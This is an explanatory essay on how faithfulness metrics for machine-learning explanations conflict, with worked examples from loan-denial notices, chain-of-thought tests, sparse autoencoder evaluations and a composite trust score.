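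Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are also quick to compute. But some of their real explanations rank words by how much removing each one lowers the score. Comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing, so the comparison favours it. The result also depends on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports a diagnosticity of only 0.394 for a normalised version of comprehensiveness on a partly different set of texts.

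Random scores are also an easy baseline to beat. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) introduces a harder test that uses language models' written explanations. It compares two versions of a model, usually made by putting false facts in the prompt. For example, one version is given the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions research is therefore faithful to the first version but not to the second, although it reads equally well for both.

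The table shows how often five measures preferred the faithful explanation on such fact-checking questions. A coin flip would give 0.5.

| What the measure does | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Inserts mistakes into the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrases the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Compares the input words behind the answer with those behind the explanation | 0.56 | 0.60 |

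Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result on one model and the worst on the other. Paraphrasing was the most reliable measure across the study's four tasks, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of eight combinations of task and model. No measure was significantly better than chance on questions that needed several steps of reasoning. On the analogy task, the attempts to give the models false facts often seem to have failed, so the poor results there may not be due to the measures.

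Ties were a problem here too. Cutting the reasoning short scored 0.03 on Qwen when the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.75 when they recorded how much the answer's probability changed. Anyone using these tests could easily improve them by recording the size of the change.

### When explanation methods disagree

Researchers use the term "disagreement problem" for conflicts between explanations, which are separate from conflicts between the measures used to assess them. For example, SHAP might rank income as the main reason for refusing a loan, while LIME ranks postcode first. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had met this problem in their daily work.

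Two methods can conflict in this way without either being wrong, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things about the same model. Measures of faithfulness are supposed to help people who need to choose between explanations. If these measures also disagree, the explanation people choose can depend on which measure they use.

Choosing the explanation that most methods agree on is not a safe alternative. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more. The increased agreement may mean that the model has become easier to explain, or simply that the methods are wrong about it in the same way.

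### Three choices behind every measure

Shanklin and colleagues explain why measures of faithfulness can conflict even when each works as intended. They call two measures rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, the measures rank two explanations in opposite orders.

No two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-equivalent, meaning that any two of them can rank the same explanations differently. The proof uses a model with four features and a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions.

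| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but its top two features preserve little of the score on their own. Features 2 and 3 alone preserve more, and removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score the most.

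Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices. A tester has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing measures in these terms, including the following:

| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | How results are combined |
|---|---|---|---|
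| Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| AOPC | Top-ranked features altered, in sets of increasing size | Score falls | Average |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features altered, in sets of increasing size | Score changes in either direction | Average |
| Infidelity | Any changes the tester chooses | Drop matches the attributions' prediction | Average squared error |
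| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | Drop is larger when attributions are larger | Correlation |

Small differences in how tests are defined can change how well an explanation does. If altering a top-ranked feature raises the model's output score, the explanation does better on the prediction gap but worse on AOPC. Doubling every attribution leaves faithfulness correlation unchanged but can greatly increase infidelity.

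On this view, most of the disagreement between tests comes from the ambiguity noted earlier about what a list of features means, rather than from rival ideas of faithfulness or measurement error.

This account of the measures in the table is convincing but narrow. The framework covers only measures that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes retraining and interventions on a model's internals. The measures it covers therefore already share some assumptions about what counts as evidence. Measurement error also matters. In the experiments by Tomsett and colleagues, changing only the colour of the replacement pixels produced scores that correlated with the original ones at between 0.57 and 0.77.

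### Which reasons a loan notice should give

Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. They examine a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their risk scores among factors such as credit history. The notice then names the factors with the largest shares.

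They show that this is equivalent to choosing the notice with the highest score on a form of faithfulness correlation. To compute this score, the tester changes random groups of the applicant's factors to the reference values. For each group, the tester records how far the risk score falls and what share of the notice's reasons the group contains. A notice scores well if these two quantities rise together.

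The setting helps to justify the choice of reference profile. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the reference should be close to the approval threshold. Such a reference also shows applicants where they fell short, and it matches one of the methods in the official commentary. The procedure allows it, but the Wells Fargo researchers' own illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. The commentary also accepts a comparison with all applicants, so the argument for a reference near the threshold is that it serves applicants best, not that the law requires it.

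How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
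| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that lists two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, although improving either of the other factors would help the applicant more. The applicant would also have no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it were wrong.

Ranking factors by the last column isn't always better. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one alone doesn't remove the penalty, so the notice might name neither. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases, and they leave the choices of favourable response and aggregation to future work. Their analysis gives an auditor specific questions to ask a lender, such as why it divides joint effects equally.

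### One tool, five verdicts

Tests of different kinds can disagree even more than measures of faithfulness do. Sparse autoencoders are a good example because researchers have tested them in many ways.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability scores | Pass | A language model can usually tell from a feature's description which texts activate it. |
| Random baselines | Mixed | Trained SAEs reconstruct activations better, but partly random ones score almost as well on interpretability. |
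| Interventions on components | Fail | SAE features were no better than neurons for locating variables that researchers had named. |
| Audits for hidden behaviours | Mixed | SAEs added little on average, but gave decisive clues about a few models. |
| Prediction of natural behaviour | Fail | No predictor did better with SAE features than by reading the conversation alone. |

These results come from different SAEs on different models, which may explain some of the variation. But the results could easily vary in the same way for a single feature. Suppose a language model assesses loan applications, and one SAE feature activates on postcodes. The description "postcodes" is accurate, so the feature passes the automated test. A feature from a network with random weights could pass this test too.

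Now suppose the model ignores postcodes when it makes decisions. Changing the feature then doesn't change the outcome, so the feature fails a test of whether the model uses it. It also doesn't help someone predict what the model would decide if the applicant moved house, because they can already see the postcode in the application and the feature doesn't show whether the postcode affects the decision. An auditor who hadn't thought about postcodes might still find the feature useful as a suggestion of what to test.

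The results don't contradict each other, because the automated score is about which text activates a feature, while the intervention is about what the feature does. Researchers therefore can't use a good interpretability score as evidence that the model relies on the feature.

The last two tests in the table are also hard to pass because an SAE gets credit only for what it adds beyond talking to the model or reading the conversation.

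### Trust scores and what averages hide

Some researchers combine several tests into one number. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, propose a Trust Score:

trust = α · robustness + β · fidelity, with α + β = 1

Robustness measures how little an attribution changes when noise is added to the input. Fidelity is based on removing the features with the highest attributions. Both weights are 0.5 by default. The researchers tried the score on models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar's regions from 253 records. Two of the results were almost equal:

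| Model, explained with SHAP | Robustness | Fidelity | Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (a set of decision trees) | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 |
| Neural network trained to limit overfitting | 0.748 | 0.866 | 0.807 |

Someone who saw only the last column would think the explanations were about equally good and had the same strengths. Ralinirina and colleagues acknowledge that a single number loses nuance. They argue that the weights make the trade-off explicit, but that is true only if readers also see the separate scores.

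The fidelity formula has a more basic problem:

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with top features removed)| / |f(x)|

The formula gives a fidelity of 1 when removing the top features changes nothing, although the paper interprets a value near 1 as a sign that removing them noticeably changes the prediction. The formula therefore gives high scores to explanations that name irrelevant features. The published figures fit the formula, since fidelity generally falls as more features are removed. If fidelity measured the size of the change instead, the Trust Scores in the table would be about 0.68 for XGBoost and 0.44 for the neural network. XGBoost would then lead by about 0.24, whereas the network leads by 0.008 in the published scores.

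High robustness can also be a bad sign. For some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an attribution of zero. These all-zero explanations count as stable, so they raise the average robustness score.

Averages can also hide problems when the measures themselves are tested. In one MetaQuantus experiment, max-sensitivity averaged 0.60 across four checks, but its individual scores were 0.45, 1.00, 0.92 and 0.02. The last score means that the measure almost never rated the explanations as worse when strong noise disrupted the network.

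*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes an alternative for counterfactual explanations, whose quality measures often conflict. For instance, the smallest change that would get a loan approved may describe an applicant unlike any real one. The proposal is to collect explanations from several methods and discard an explanation only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining explanations form a Pareto front. This rule would keep both rows of the Trust Score table.

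If too many explanations remain, Stefanowski suggests choosing the one closest to an imaginary explanation with the best value on every measure. This combines the measures into a single number again, and that number depends on how they are scaled. Some rule of this kind is hard to avoid for a rejected applicant, who may need one recommendation, but an auditor can ask for all the separate scores.
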